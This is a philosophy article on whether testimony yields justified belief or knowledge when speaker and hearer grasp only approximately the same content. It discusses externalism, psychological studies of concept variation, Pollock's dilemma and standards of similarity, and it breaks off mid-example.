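# Testimony and warranted belief when speaker and hearer share concepts only approximately

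## Testimony, content and warrant

In philosophy, testimony means one person telling another something, in speech or in writing, and not only in court. Most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or last night's match comes from testimony. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists the field's central questions as when beliefs based on testimony are justified, when they amount to knowledge, and why.

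A man calls a hospital to ask whether he can visit his mother. A nurse tells him that everyone on the ward has had the flu this week, and he believes her. She means influenza, the disease caused by a particular group of viruses. He has never thought about viruses and takes flu to be a heavy cold with a fever. So he believes something very close to what she said, but not exactly that. If his sister asks how he knows, he will say that the nurse told him, but it is not obvious that he is right. Can a belief acquired this way be justified, or count as knowledge, and is he relying on the nurse's word for it? Most work on testimony does not address these questions, because it starts with cases in which the hearer has grasped exactly what the speaker asserted.

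### Testimonial belief

A testimonial belief is a belief that a person forms by accepting what she takes a speaker to have asserted. This excludes beliefs that speech merely causes. Audi (2017), in *O lugar do testemunho na estrutura do conhecimento e da justificação*, the Portuguese translation of a 1997 article, describes a man who wrongly believes that he is a tenor but declares, in a baritone voice, that he has a baritone voice. A listener can learn from this that he is a baritone, but she learns it from the sound of his voice and could have learned it from other words spoken in the same voice. For Audi, a belief rests on testimony only if the believer holds it because the speaker affirmed it, and not because of the way he affirmed it. Jennifer Lackey, in *Testimonial knowledge*, uses a similar example with a soprano and concludes that the listener's knowledge is perceptual, because testimonial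 knowledge has to rest on the content of what the speaker said.

Understanding the words is not enough either. In *Testimony as Speech Act, Testimony as Source*, Graham discusses a hearer who counts the speakers at a long event. The tenth speaker opens by saying that she is the tenth. He understands her and agrees, but he relies on his own count, so he believes what she said without believing *her*.

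Audi also mentions a case closer to the hospital one. A hearer knows that a certain speaker always exaggerates his achievements, so she scales down whatever he tells her. Her resulting belief differs in content from what he asserted, and it may well be knowledge. But she reaches it by correcting what he said rather than accepting it, whereas the man on the telephone corrects nothing and thinks he is simply taking the nurse at her word.

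Philosophers disagree about how far a testimonial belief may depend on anything besides the testimony. Kenyon, in *Noninferentialism and testimonial belief fixation*, objects that Audi's distinction groups together two very different hearers. One doesn't understand a word the speaker says, but gathers that she has a cold from the congested way she says so. The other understands an assertion and believes it partly because he thinks the speaker competent and sincere. Kenyon considers the second a straightforward case of testimonial belief, and surely he is right. People who trust a friend usually have some opinion of her, and they still learn from what she tells them.

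The phrase "what she takes a speaker to have asserted" departs from common practice. Graham describes a consensus that a belief is testimony-based if it originates in a speech act of stating something and the hearer forms it by comprehending and accepting the speaker's offer. His formula uses the same letter, P, for what the speaker states and what the hearer believes. Taken strictly, this means the man on the telephone has no testimony-based belief, so the question of how good his belief is would not arise. The looser wording allows that question. Graham himself holds that the epistemology of testimony covers a wider class of beliefs, all those that rest on comprehending what someone has said.

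### Contents and what they represent

The content of an assertion or a belief is what it represents as being the case. Contents are made up of concepts, so the content of the nurse's statement includes whatever concept she expresses with "flu". The truth conditions of a content are the circumstances in which it is true. Her statement is true if everyone on the ward has had influenza, and his belief is true if everyone has had a heavy cold with a fever. Either could be true while the other is false. If some other virus had swept the ward, his belief could have been true and her statement false. The reverse would have held if everyone had caught influenza but nobody had run a fever. Suppose that neither happened, and that both of them are right.

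Contents can also differ while their truth conditions stay the same. In the standard example, Venus has two old names, Hesperus for the bright body people saw in the evening and Phosphorus for the one they saw in the morning. A stargazer who didn't know that these were one planet could rationally accept that Hesperus is bright and doubt that Phosphorus is. Philosophers who follow Gottlob Frege conclude that "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" express two contents, because a rational person does not accept and doubt the same thing at once. Yet both represent the same planet as bright, and no circumstance could make one true and the other false. Other philosophers distinguish contents more coarsely, only by what they represent, and would say that the stargazer has a single content which he meets in two guises. The finer notion is more useful wherever two people may think about one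 thing in different ways.

A mismatch occurs when the hearer's content differs from the content the speaker asserted. On the finer notion, two contents can differ yet represent the same thing, as with Venus, and then the truth of what the speaker said guarantees the truth of what the hearer believes. In the hospital case, what the nurse said makes the man's belief likely, since most people with influenza run a fever, but it could have been true while his belief was false.

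### Justification and knowledge

Warrant is whatever makes a belief epistemically good, meaning good as an attempt to get things right. Justification and knowledge are different forms of warrant. Roughly, a person's belief is justified if it is reasonable for her to hold it, even if it is false. She knows something only if her belief is true and she did not reach the truth by luck.

Audi describes a case in which testimony gives a hearer justification without knowledge. A woman correctly guesses that a lecturer lost his temper, and tells a friend that he did. The friend has good reason to think her honest and observant, so he is justified in believing her. According to Audi, the friend does not know that the lecturer lost his temper, because she had no knowledge to give him. More tentatively, Audi also allows for knowledge without justification. A man with an excellent memory may know that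 an acquaintance is coming to a meeting in December long after he has forgotten the letter in which she told him.

Some philosophers deny that a speaker must know what she says for a hearer to gain knowledge from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes Lackey's example of a creationist teacher who follows the textbooks and tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe it, so she doesn't know it, but her pupils seem to learn it from her. Lackey's earlier article, *Testimonial knowledge and transmission* (1999), also concludes that testimony can generate knowledge as well as pass it on. The dispute matters for mismatch because a hearer whose content differs from the speaker's believes something that the speaker may never have considered. If he can know only what she already knew, a mismatch will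 often rule out knowledge, however careful both of them were.

A belief is safe if, formed in the same way, it could not easily have been false. Someone who glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago will form a true belief about the time, and a justified one if the clock had always been reliable before. But if she had looked five minutes later, her belief would have been false. Her belief is therefore unsafe, and for that reason many philosophers deny that she knows the time. *Testimony, Transmission, and Safety* (Horvath 2008) applies a safety account of knowledge to testimony.

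A defeater is information that removes or weakens the warrant for a belief, and it can do so even when it is misleading. In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an optometrist warns a patient that her eyes will be unreliable for a few hours after an examination. On the way home she seems to see a puppy in a field. Her eyes have recovered early, but because of the warning she is not justified in trusting them. In the hospital case, a hint that the nurse and the man use "flu" differently would be a defeater for his belief, but he has had no such hint.

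Reductionists, such as Elizabeth Fricker in *Against Gullibility*, hold that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if she has positive reasons to think that what he says is reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately come from testimony. Non-reductionists hold that she may believe him without such reasons, as long as she has no undefeated defeater. A slight misunderstanding poses a difficulty for both views, because the hearer's reasons, or her right to trust, apply primarily to what the speaker actually said.

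### The same-content and similar-content conditions

Philosophers who ask how closely the hearer's content must fit the speaker's can choose between two conditions:

1. The same-content condition: a hearer gains knowledge through testimony only if she believes the very content that the speaker asserted.
2. The similar-content condition: a hearer gains knowledge through testimony only if she believes a content appropriately similar to the one that the speaker asserted.

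Writers on testimony usually assume the same-content condition, and few argue for it. They often introduce it through their notation, by using a single letter for both the statement and the belief. Lackey's 1999 article, for example, describes the task as explaining "how hearers can come to know that p through a speaker's statement that p". Fricker is more explicit in *Testimony and Epistemic Autonomy* (2006), where she writes that the proposition which the teller presents as true "must be identical with the one grasped by her audience". Lackey may simply be starting with simple cases, whereas Fricker is stating a requirement. However, a footnote in Fricker's later work suggests that what counts as saying the same thing may vary with the context, which brings her closer to the similar-content condition.

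Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient for knowledge. If the nurse was guessing, or had mixed up two wards, the man could understand exactly what she said and still not know anything about the flu. Anyone who adopts either condition must also say what else knowledge requires, for instance that the speaker must know what she asserts, or that the hearer must have reasons to trust her. The hearer must also arrive at the content reliably. If a man on a crackling line catches three words and guesses the rest, he may arrive at exactly what the nurse said, but we wouldn't attribute his success to her telling him.

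Identity is the limiting case of similarity, so any exchange that satisfies the same-content condition also satisfies the similar-content condition. The converse fails, and how far the two conditions differ depends on what "appropriately" means, which a theory still has to specify. Both conditions concern knowledge, so someone could require identical contents for knowledge and still grant that a hearer who gets the content slightly wrong is justified in what she believes.

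The same-content condition seems unproblematic if people who share a language also share their concepts. But if they often do not, the condition could make knowledge through testimony rare, a result hardly anyone in the field would accept. The similar-content condition avoids this result, but Sanford Goldberg, who defends the same-content condition, has argued that a hearer whose belief has merely similar content is no longer relying on the speaker.

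### Three kinds of gap

The nurse's sentence illustrates three of the ways a hearer can understand a sentence only approximately.

The speaker and the hearer may use the same word to express different concepts. At the start of the case, she thinks of influenza, while he thinks of heavy colds with a fever.

The speaker and hearer may instead read the context differently. Suppose the man and the nurse have the same concept of flu, but by "everyone on the ward" she means the patients, and he takes her to include the staff. Whom "everyone" covers depends on the occasion as well as the word's meaning. He now believes something stronger than she asserted, and his belief would be false if even one porter on the ward were healthy.

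A hearer may also get the content right but understand it poorly. Suppose the man knows only that flu is an illness and that doctors can test for it, and would accept their correction on everything else. Many philosophers would say that he uses the word as his community does and believes exactly what the nurse told him. If so, he satisfies even the same-content condition. But he could not say how flu differs from a cold, or why it should keep him away from the ward, and one may wonder how much he has learned.

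Philosophers disagree about when someone has a different concept and when he understands a shared one poorly. On one view, the man who calls every feverish cold the flu has a concept of his own. On another, he has the nurse's concept but falsely believes that any heavy cold with a fever is flu. The views differ on whether his community helps to determine what he thinks, and nothing he says on the telephone will settle that. It is easier to find out whom the nurse meant by "everyone", since he can ask her whether the staff have had it too.

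## Why speaker and hearer often grasp different contents

Whether the man on the telephone has the nurse's concept of flu depends partly on what determines a person's concepts. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, uses a thought experiment about a man with arthritis to argue that other people help to determine them.

### Concepts and communities

The man has many ordinary beliefs about his illness. He correctly thinks that he has had arthritis for years and that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles. He also mistakenly thinks that it has now spread to his thigh. He tells his doctor, who replies that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he gives up the idea and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

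Burge then imagines the same man growing up in a different community. Up to the moment he first reports his fear to the doctor, his body, his sensations and the words he hears and says are exactly the same as in the first case. The only difference is that doctors, dictionary writers and informed laypeople in this community also apply the word "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh.

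In the imagined community, the word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis, and the man has no other word that does. Burge concludes that the man has no beliefs about arthritis there. When he says that he has arthritis in his thigh, he expresses some other belief, which may well be true. Nothing inside the man has changed, so the difference in what he believes must come from the people around him.

Content externalism is the view that what a person thinks depends partly on her community or surroundings. Burge's argument for it depends heavily on the first step, in which the man has the ordinary concept of arthritis even though he gets a basic fact about it wrong. The man accepts the doctor's correction, which supports this step. If he had a private concept that covered ailments in the thigh, he could have replied that they were talking about different things.

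If Burge is right, people can easily share contents. The doctor knows far more about arthritis than the patient, but they say the same thing when they call it painful. The same is true of the nurse and the man on the telephone when they talk about flu, as long as he would let a doctor correct him about it.

Some philosophers use this result to argue for externalism itself. Pollock (2023) explains in *Testimonial knowledge and content preservation* that both Goldberg and Mikkel Gerken start from the claim that hearers come to know the very contents that speakers assert, and conclude that externalism must be true. Anyone who thinks that a similar content is enough for knowledge can reject both that claim and externalism, and still agree that people learn a great deal from each other.

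Content internalism is the view that what a person thinks depends only on factors internal to her, such as the inferences she is disposed to draw. Burge's patient is internally the same in both communities, so an internalist has to say that he thinks the same thing in both. She will probably say that the patient has his own concept, which covers the ailment in his thigh, and that his belief is true in both communities. But then the doctor did not really contradict him, and it is odd that he backed down. The internalist can reply that the patient learned how doctors use the word and decided to use it the same way. That is possible, but the patient himself would not describe the conversation that way.

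Internalism allows people to share concepts. Two people share a concept if they match in the internal respects that fix it, so how often people share concepts depends on which respects those are. If a rough definition is enough, such as "painful disease of the joints", then many people share the concept of arthritis. Radical holists, however, hold that a concept depends on its connections with all of a person's other concepts, so that any difference in belief, however remote, makes a difference to every concept she has. Two rheumatologists who agreed about everything to do with joints would still have different concepts of arthritis if only one of them thought that Lisbon was north of Madrid. If radical holists were right, nobody would ever grasp exactly what anyone else asserted, and the same-content condition would rule out knowledge through testimony.

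Internalists can avoid this extreme, but they then have to say which beliefs fix a concept and which are merely beliefs about the thing. The more beliefs they count as fixing a concept, the more often two people's concepts will fail to match.

### How much people's concepts vary

Psychologists have tried to measure this variation. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked half of them about animals and the other half about American politicians. Each participant was given one target and judged which of two other animals or politicians was more similar to it, for example whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each participant saw 36 pairs, each shown twice.

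Participants gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, so they were not guessing. Agreement between different people averaged only 50%, but this figure is hard to interpret. If a fraction p of a large group chooses one of two options, two members agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 50%. The averages for individual words ranged from 33% to 62%, so the measure cannot be simple agreement between pairs, although Marti and colleagues describe it that way.

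Their main analysis does not depend on this figure. They used a statistical method that sorts participants into groups with similar answers and favours fewer groups unless the data support more. They set its noise allowance to match the 88%, so that people's ordinary inconsistency would not produce extra groups. With about 100 participants for each word, they found 5 to 13 variants of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. The chance that two randomly chosen people had the same variant was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians.

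A second experiment used a different task and gave similar results. A thousand people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart. The analysis found 6 to 11 variants for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Most participants agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but were divided over whether seals are graceful.

People who disagree about whether seals are graceful may still have the same concept of a seal. They would point to the same animals if asked to find the seals, and an externalist will say that they share a concept and differ in their opinions. Marti and colleagues also note that the participants may have differed over the meaning of the feature word. The experiments therefore cannot settle whether externalism or internalism is correct. But they do show that if judgements of similarity and typical features help determine which concept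 a person has, as many internalists think, then a speaker and hearer will often have different concepts even of common animals.

People's judgments about a word can vary even when the case isn't borderline. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues found evidence of this in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (2025). They had 253 people adjust the features of cartoon faces to make them look happy, sad or hard to classify, and then had 684 others rate how well each of six emotion words fitted the faces. When the researchers combined the six ratings into a positive and a negative score, raters disagreed most about the ambiguous faces. But ratings for the word "happy" varied more on the clearly happy faces than on the ambiguous ones, which uncertainty about borderline cases can't explain. The raters used a slider, though, and two people can agree that a face is happy while disagreeing about how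 happy it is.

The evidence on words for quantities bears more directly on truth conditions. *Are Semantic Representations Stable?* (2026) reviews studies in which people differed systematically, not just through careless answers, in how they understood "many" and "some". They also differed over how large a share counts as "most", more than they did over "more than half". Suppose 11 out of 20 patients have recovered, and the nurse therefore says that most of them have. If the man would not call anything below 15 "most", then what she said is true and what he believes is false. An externalist could answer that "most" has a fixed meaning in English and that one of them has misunderstood it. But there are no experts on "most" to whom both of them would defer, so it is less clear what fixes that meaning.

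Some research suggests that concepts also shift within a single person. *Centroid analysis* (2026) describes a study by Johns of 500 Reddit users' writing, which found that word meanings differed between users and also between the same user's discussions of different topics. However, *Mind Melds* (2024) presents evidence that verbal labels bring people's representations closer together, and points out that people cannot share a language without sharing at least some concepts. This is a reason to expect most mismatches to be small, but not to expect exact matches.

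### Pollock's dilemma

Even two people with exactly the same concepts can read the context differently, as with the nurse's "everyone on the ward". As Pollock notes, externalism may make it easier for a hearer to recover the concepts in the sentence, but it doesn't help the hearer recover the rest of what the speaker meant on that occasion.

Pollock turns this into an argument against the same-content condition, or what she calls the Content Preservation Model. She argues that four claims, the first three of them widely accepted, cannot all be true:

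1. In a successful exchange, the hearer comes to believe the very content that the speaker asserted.
2. Exchanges often succeed, so people gain a great deal of knowledge through testimony.
3. This knowledge is usually informative, in that it rules out possibilities which the hearer had left open and allows her to draw new conclusions.
4. For most utterances, no content is both informative and easy to share.

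Someone who accepts the first and fourth claims has to give up either the second or the third, and so conclude either that people seldom learn anything through testimony or that what they learn is mostly trivial. Few epistemologists would accept either conclusion, so the argument depends on the fourth claim, which Pollock spends most of the paper defending.

She starts with minimal content, which is roughly what a sentence's words and grammar express with very little help from context. Emma Borg, who defends the notion, suggests that the minimal content of "Jill is ready" is that Jill is ready for something. Herman Cappelen and Ernest Lepore, who also defend it, say only that the sentence is true if Jill is ready, and leave it to metaphysicians to explain what being ready is. Any English speaker can recover such a content, regardless of who is speaking or when. But a hearer who believes only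 that Jill is ready for something has learned nothing, since everyone is always ready for something.

Other minimal contents are obviously false. The minimal content of "Every beer is in the bucket" is that every beer in the universe is in the bucket. A host who says this at a party is usually telling his guests something true and useful about where to find the drinks, but they can't come to know the minimal content, because nobody can know a falsehood. Nor would anyone hold the host responsible for claiming it. So if the content of testimony is minimal, much testimony conveys something the hearer already knew or could not know.

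Maximal content, at the other extreme, is everything the speaker primarily means to communicate. When someone says that Jill is ready, she may mean that Jill is ready to invigilate the philosophy exam, or to parachute out of an aeroplane. Maximal content is informative, and it is what people ordinarily care about when they ask what someone said. But the words supply only a small part of it. The hearer has to fill in the rest from her beliefs about the situation, the speaker and how such things usually go, and her beliefs never entirely match the speaker's.

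Defenders of maximal content admit this. Pollock quotes Robyn Carston, who says that hearers seldom if ever replicate the speaker's thought perfectly, and that communication succeeds when the hearer's interpretation resembles that thought closely enough. Cappelen and Lepore agree that exact sharing would be miraculous on this view, but they count that as an objection to it. The problem is worst between strangers, who know little about each other's assumptions. Yet Goldberg treats exchanges between strangers as test cases for a theory of testimony, because people seem to learn from strangers all the time. Peet has used similar examples to argue that a hearer may arrive at a true content only by luck. Pollock makes the simpler point that hearers will seldom arrive at exactly the speaker's content.

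#### The middle position

An obvious response is to look for an intermediate content, rich enough to be worth knowing but simple enough to share. Pollock examines a proposal by Anders Schoubye and Andreas Stokke, who rely on the idea that a conversation always addresses some question, which linguists call the question under discussion. On their account, what a speaker says is the weakest proposition that at least partly answers this question and either entails the minimal content of her sentence or follows from it.

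In their example, engineers are choosing a material for a space shuttle. One says the material must carry 35 tons, cope with extreme temperatures and survive severe dust storms, and asks what would be strong enough. Another answers, "Steel is strong enough." By itself, this could mean that steel is strong enough for anything. As an answer to the question, it means that steel is strong enough to do those three things. Both engineers can work this out because both heard the question.

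Pollock objects that this content is still too weak. It would be true even if steel could bear the heat for only ten seconds, or if the walls of the shuttle had to be three kilometres thick. Surely the engineer who answered the question meant to rule out these possibilities, and the engineer who asked it comes to believe something that does.

The first engineer already knows that a shuttle has to last for years and can't have walls three kilometres thick. But she was asking whether steel meets those requirements, so she has to learn that from the answer and can't fill it in herself.

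Alternatively, one could say the question under discussion included these requirements all along, even though nobody stated them. The content is then informative enough, but the engineers can agree on it exactly only if they have the same unstated requirements in mind, down to the number of years and the thickness of the walls, and they probably don't. Pollock thinks each detail that makes the content more informative also gives the speaker and hearer another chance to differ, so she expects other intermediate views to fail in the same way.

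A defender of the same-content condition might reply with a less detailed claim, that steel is strong enough *for this shuttle*, whatever that turns out to require. Both engineers could believe this, and it would settle the practical question even if they had different ideas about the requirements. The reply has some force when speaker and hearer share a project. It is less convincing when a stranger says that the path is easy enough or the water warm enough, because speaker and hearer may not have the same purpose in mind.

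#### Defending shared content

Pollock's fourth claim is about most utterances, and she allows for exceptions. People can bring the minimal content closer to what they mean by using longer, more explicit sentences, as lawyers do in contracts. Timetables may be another exception. A notice that the last train to Leeds on 4 May leaves at 22.40 is useful and leaves little for the reader to fill in. So the same-content condition may be realistic for some written testimony. But people are rarely this explicit in conversation, because it takes effort and a rough understanding is usually enough.

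The best defence of minimal content comes from Borg's more recent work, where she distinguishes two ways speakers are answerable for what they say. They have strict linguistic liability for the minimal content and conversational liability for the richer content they convey. People appeal to strict linguistic liability when they ask whether someone lied in the strictest sense. If Borg is right, speakers sometimes assert minimal contents, and since hearers can easily recover these, the same-content condition would often hold for them.

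Pollock replies with the example "There is milk in the fridge". The minimal content of this sentence is true even if the only milk is a little that has dried on the ceiling of the fridge. A host who says it to a guest with a cup of black coffee may be strictly liable for no more than that content. But the guest comes to believe, as the host intended, that there is milk he can put in his coffee. If he finds only the dried milk, he can legitimately complain, even if the host can insist that he didn't technically lie. Borg herself accepts that speakers often assert richer contents, so she and Pollock may not disagree much. Strict liability matters in court, where a witness may have to answer for her exact words, but it is a poor guide to what the guest relied on.

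Pollock also considers several ways of relaxing the model so that the hearer needs only part of the content, or any content within a range the speaker would accept. She regards these as rivals to the same-content condition, since the content may still change as people pass it on. A hearer could instead adopt whatever the speaker meant without working out what it was, but Pollock argues that he would then hardly be able to use what he had learned.

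### Why people rarely notice

Mismatch is common, but people seldom complain of it. One explanation is that they expect others to think as they do. Marti and colleagues asked participants, at each choice between two animals or politicians, how many people out of 100 would agree with them. On average, participants expected about two thirds to agree, almost regardless of how many actually did. Even when practically nobody else gave the same answer, most thought they were in the majority. Their estimates rose only for questions on which more than about 80% agreed.

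Speakers are also too confident that they have got their meaning across. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) had participants say ambiguous sentences aloud while trying to convey one particular meaning to a listener. "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", for example, leaves open who is on the bicycle. Speakers expected to be understood more often than they were. According to the University of Chicago Chronicle, this continued even after a warning, because speakers thought their intonation would make the meaning clear. They overestimated themselves more with ambiguous grammar than with ambiguous words, perhaps because it is more obvious that intonation can't settle which sense of a word they mean.

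Keysar and Henly also tested overhearers, after telling them what the speaker meant. The overhearers did not systematically overestimate how well the listener would understand, so knowing the intended meaning cannot alone explain the speakers' mistake. Keysar suggests that speakers have an illusion of control, like people who feel more likely to win a lottery when they have picked the numbers themselves.

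Lau, Geipel and colleagues (2022), in *The extreme illusion of understanding*, found that native speakers of Mandarin overestimated how well even English-speaking Americans understood what they said in Chinese. Hearers also overestimate their own understanding, and *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026) suggests that they do so more when the two languages are similar. Italian speakers overestimated their understanding of what a speaker meant more when they listened to Spanish than when they listened to Northern Jiangsu Chinese. These results concern whole languages and may not carry over to small differences between two people's concepts. If they do carry over, the man on the telephone is especially likely to miss a misunderstanding, because nearly everything the nurse says makes sense to him.

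The way people process language may also hide their mistakes from them. *Making it precise* (Drożdżowicz 2022) surveys experiments suggesting that hearers often settle for a rough representation of a sentence without noticing that it is rough. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer without pointing out that it was Noah. In another experiment, participants read sentences similar to "While Mary bathed the baby played in the crib" and then paraphrased them. Grammatically, Mary is bathing herself while the baby plays, but readers of such sentences tended to retain the misreading that Mary bathes the baby.

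Hearers can misunderstand even short, unambiguous sentences. Participants asked who did the biting in "The dog was bitten by the man" tended to choose the dog, although they were under little time pressure. One explanation is that they replaced an unlikely meaning with a more likely one. If so, people will tend to misunderstand testimony when it is surprising, and therefore most informative.

Many of these sentences are strange, and the experiments do not measure how often people misunderstand each other in ordinary conversation. Drożdżowicz says this rate is very hard to estimate, and her pessimism is limited. She thinks the comprehension system works with imprecise representations because they are efficient and keep conversation flowing. People can still reconsider, or ask the speaker what she meant, when they notice a problem or when a lot depends on the answer. For example, a patient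 who hears that he needs an operation will probably ask which one.

Usually, however, speakers and hearers don't check that they have understood each other. Pollock, drawing partly on Drożdżowicz and Peet, gives some plausible reasons. It would be rude to make a friend prove that he had understood every remark. A slightly wrong interpretation is often close to the truth, so it causes no trouble that would reveal the mistake. And much testimony comes from books, television and websites, which give the audience little opportunity to ask what was meant.

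That people rarely notice mismatches is therefore poor evidence that mismatches are rare. Internalists should expect them with ordinary nouns, and externalists at least with words like "ready" and "enough", unless they accept that testimony conveys only minimal contents. But a hearer who grasps a slightly different content may still have justification or knowledge. Pollock's argument implies otherwise only if one keeps the same-content condition. She thinks that condition is what should be reconsidered, and she leaves open how reliable hearers can be without it. In one of her examples, a speaker thinks milk is fresh enough if it has been in the fridge for no more than ten days, while the hearer's limit is three. If the milk is five days old, the speaker says something true and the hearer believes something false. If it is one day old, they are both right, although they still differ about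 what "milk in the fridge" requires.

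## What "close enough" could mean

In Pollock's milk example, the speaker's ten-day limit and the hearer's three-day limit lead to nearly the same belief. Both people think there is usable milk in the fridge, and on most days they would act alike. But when the milk is five days old, only the speaker is right. Anyone who accepts the similar-content condition has to say whether these two contents are similar enough, and by what standard. There are at least six candidates:

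1. Similar inferential role: the hearer would draw mostly the same conclusions from her content as the speaker would from his, and would count mostly the same things as evidence for it.
2. Same reference: the matching concepts in the two contents pick out the same things, properties and relations, and fit together in the same way.
3. Same truth conditions: there is no possible circumstance in which one content is true and the other false.
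4. Shared entailments: something informative about the speaker's topic follows from both contents.
5. Acceptable range: the hearer's content is one of those that the speaker would have been happy for her to take from his words.
6. Usefulness for the purpose: in the circumstances, the hearer does as well by acting on her content as she would by acting on the speaker's.

Sameness of reference is a stricter standard than sameness of truth conditions. "Leeds is north of Derby" and "Derby is south of Leeds" are true in the same circumstances, although "north of" and "south of" refer to different relations. The difference seems harmless here, but it matters in mathematics, where every truth holds in all possible circumstances. Suppose a teacher says that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and a pupil takes her to mean that there are infinitely many even numbers. What she said and what he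 understood have the same truth conditions, but he hasn't learned anything close to what she told him.

One standard requires the two contents to represent the same thing, and the other requires them to be true in the same circumstances. Different contents can meet either standard only if contents can also differ in some other way, as Fregeans think the contents of "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" do. The milk contents fail both standards, because a five-day-old carton makes one true and the other false.

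### Similarity without identity

Holists think people hardly ever share a concept exactly, so similar inferential role is their natural standard for "close enough". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism*, theories that identify a word's meaning with its inferential role can lead to holism. Holists often respond to the worry that nobody could then understand anybody else by saying that similar concepts are enough.

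Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argue that holists are not entitled to this reply. Similarity, unlike identity, is always similarity in some respect. One way to measure the similarity of two concepts is to count their shared features, perhaps giving some more weight. Paul Churchland, whom they are criticising, prefers to place concepts in a space with several dimensions. In a simple space for faces, one dimension might be the width of the nose, and faces that people find similar would lie close together. Either method works only if both people have the same features or dimensions.

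Suppose one person thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's concept of Nebraska has a position on a dimension that the second person lacks, and the method does not determine how similar this makes their concepts. It also does not determine how similar their concepts are if they have the same dimensions but weigh them differently, for example if one thinks being well read matters more for philosophers than for engineers, and the other thinks the reverse. A holist who explains similarity by shared features therefore assumes that people share the concepts of those features, which she denies.

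Churchland responded by citing work by Laakso and Cottrell on measures that can compare neural networks with different inputs, connections and numbers of units. Fodor and Lepore object that these measures compare networks by how active their units are, while the dimensions of meaning are properties such as the width of a nose. Churchland would need a further argument that networks in similar states also represent similar things.

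Pollock proposed a different solution for holists in 2020. People's concepts are connected to perceptual representations, and she argues that similarities between these representations can ground comparisons between the concepts. Two people's concepts of milk, for instance, are connected to how milk looks and tastes to them. If it looks and tastes much the same to both, their concepts of milk can be compared even if the two people share no concepts exactly. This meets the demand to say in what respect the concepts are similar. The proposal seems more promising for milk than for mortgages, which people connect to perception only through many other concepts.

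In *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, Pessin (1995) concedes that holism in principle has the problems Fodor and Lepore describe, but argues that it can avoid them in practice. Psychologists such as Marti and colleagues compare people's concepts successfully, but they have to assume that their participants understand the questions in roughly the same way. Their success therefore doesn't show that concepts can be similar without any common ground.

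Cappelen and Lepore raised a related objection to relevance theory, the account of communication that Carston defends. According to Pollock, they argued in 2007 that the theory makes shared content impossible, and they doubted that hearers would recover even a similar content in any non-trivial sense. *Shared assumptions*, a reply to them, identifies two mistakes. First, Cappelen and Lepore judge communication from the viewpoint of an all-knowing observer, although parts of relevance theory concern only what the hearer herself judges. Second, their evidence concerns what they call speech act content, roughly what a speaker says in making an utterance, and their own theory does not require people to share that perfectly.

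One can also accept that similarity depends on some identity. The speaker and hearer in the milk example may have the same concepts of milk, fridges and days, and differ only over the number of days. Having so much in common makes it easy to say how their contents differ. The identity objection is therefore a problem for radical holists, but not for someone who thinks that people often interpret whole utterances slightly differently. Pollock's dilemma for the same-content condition depends only on this weaker claim.

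Similarity comes in degrees, and Pollock mentions that Bezuidenhout (1997) suggested treating communicative success as a matter of degree too. This is a sensible way to describe conversations, since a hearer can understand more or less of what someone means. But the similar-content condition is meant to settle when a hearer can know something, so it needs a threshold for similarity. It is hard to see where to set it, because closeness of meaning does not determine how likely the hearer is to be right.

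### Closeness and the chance of truth

Adding numbers to the milk example shows this. The figures in this table are invented, and in each case what the speaker says is assumed to be true.

| Speaker's limit | Hearer's limit | Age of the milk | How often the hearer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 3 days | equally likely to be any age from 1 to 10 days | 3 times in 10 |
| 10 days | 3 days | 3 days or less in 95 cases out of 100 | 95 times in 100 |
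| 3 days | 10 days | any age from 1 to 3 days | always |
| 10 days | 9 days | always exactly 10 days | never |

Neither the speaker's content nor the hearer's changes between the first two rows, so the two contents are equally similar in both. The rows differ only in how often the household buys milk. If it usually has fresh milk, the hearer will nearly always be right, and otherwise she will usually be wrong.

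The third row reverses the two limits. Similarity works the same in both directions, so the contents are still as close as before. But milk no more than three days old is also no more than ten days old, so if what the speaker said is true, what the hearer believes must now be true too. Pollock allows in a footnote that warrant may pass from speaker to hearer in cases like this. The fourth row might describe a charity that receives milk only on the milk's tenth day. The two limits are much closer than in the other rows, but the hearer is always wrong.

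If the speaker asserts p and the hearer believes q, the chance that the hearer is right when the speaker is right is P(p and q) / P(p). This depends on how often the facts fall in the gap between the two contents, where p is true and q is false. A small gap is often a good sign, because there is usually no particular reason to expect a case that falls in it, such as milk that is exactly ten days old. But the similarity of the two contents is only a rough guide to the chance that the hearer's belief is true.

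A defender of the similar-content condition could build this into the word "appropriately" by counting a content as appropriately similar only if it is likely to be true whenever the speaker's is. That would deal with the bad cases, but whether two contents were similar enough would then depend mostly on this probability, so the same pair would be similar enough in one household and not in another.

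### Overlapping contents

*Communication and Variance* (Abreu Zavaleta, 2021) also concludes that similarity is not enough. It first argues that people hardly ever assign exactly the same truth conditions to an utterance. If Anna tells John that a box is heavy, for instance, it would be a coincidence if they had exactly the same cut-off in mind.

Abreu Zavaleta does not think externalism solves this problem. Even if Anna's community helps determine what each of her thoughts means, it doesn't determine which of many possible thoughts about the box she has. He also thinks vague contents wouldn't solve the problem, since Anna and John could have any of many slightly different vague contents in mind.

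He therefore asks what a conversation can achieve without shared content. Imagine seven colours in a row. Anna calls colours 2 to 5 green, while John calls colours 3 to 6 green. She tells him that her new house is green, and the house is colour 4.

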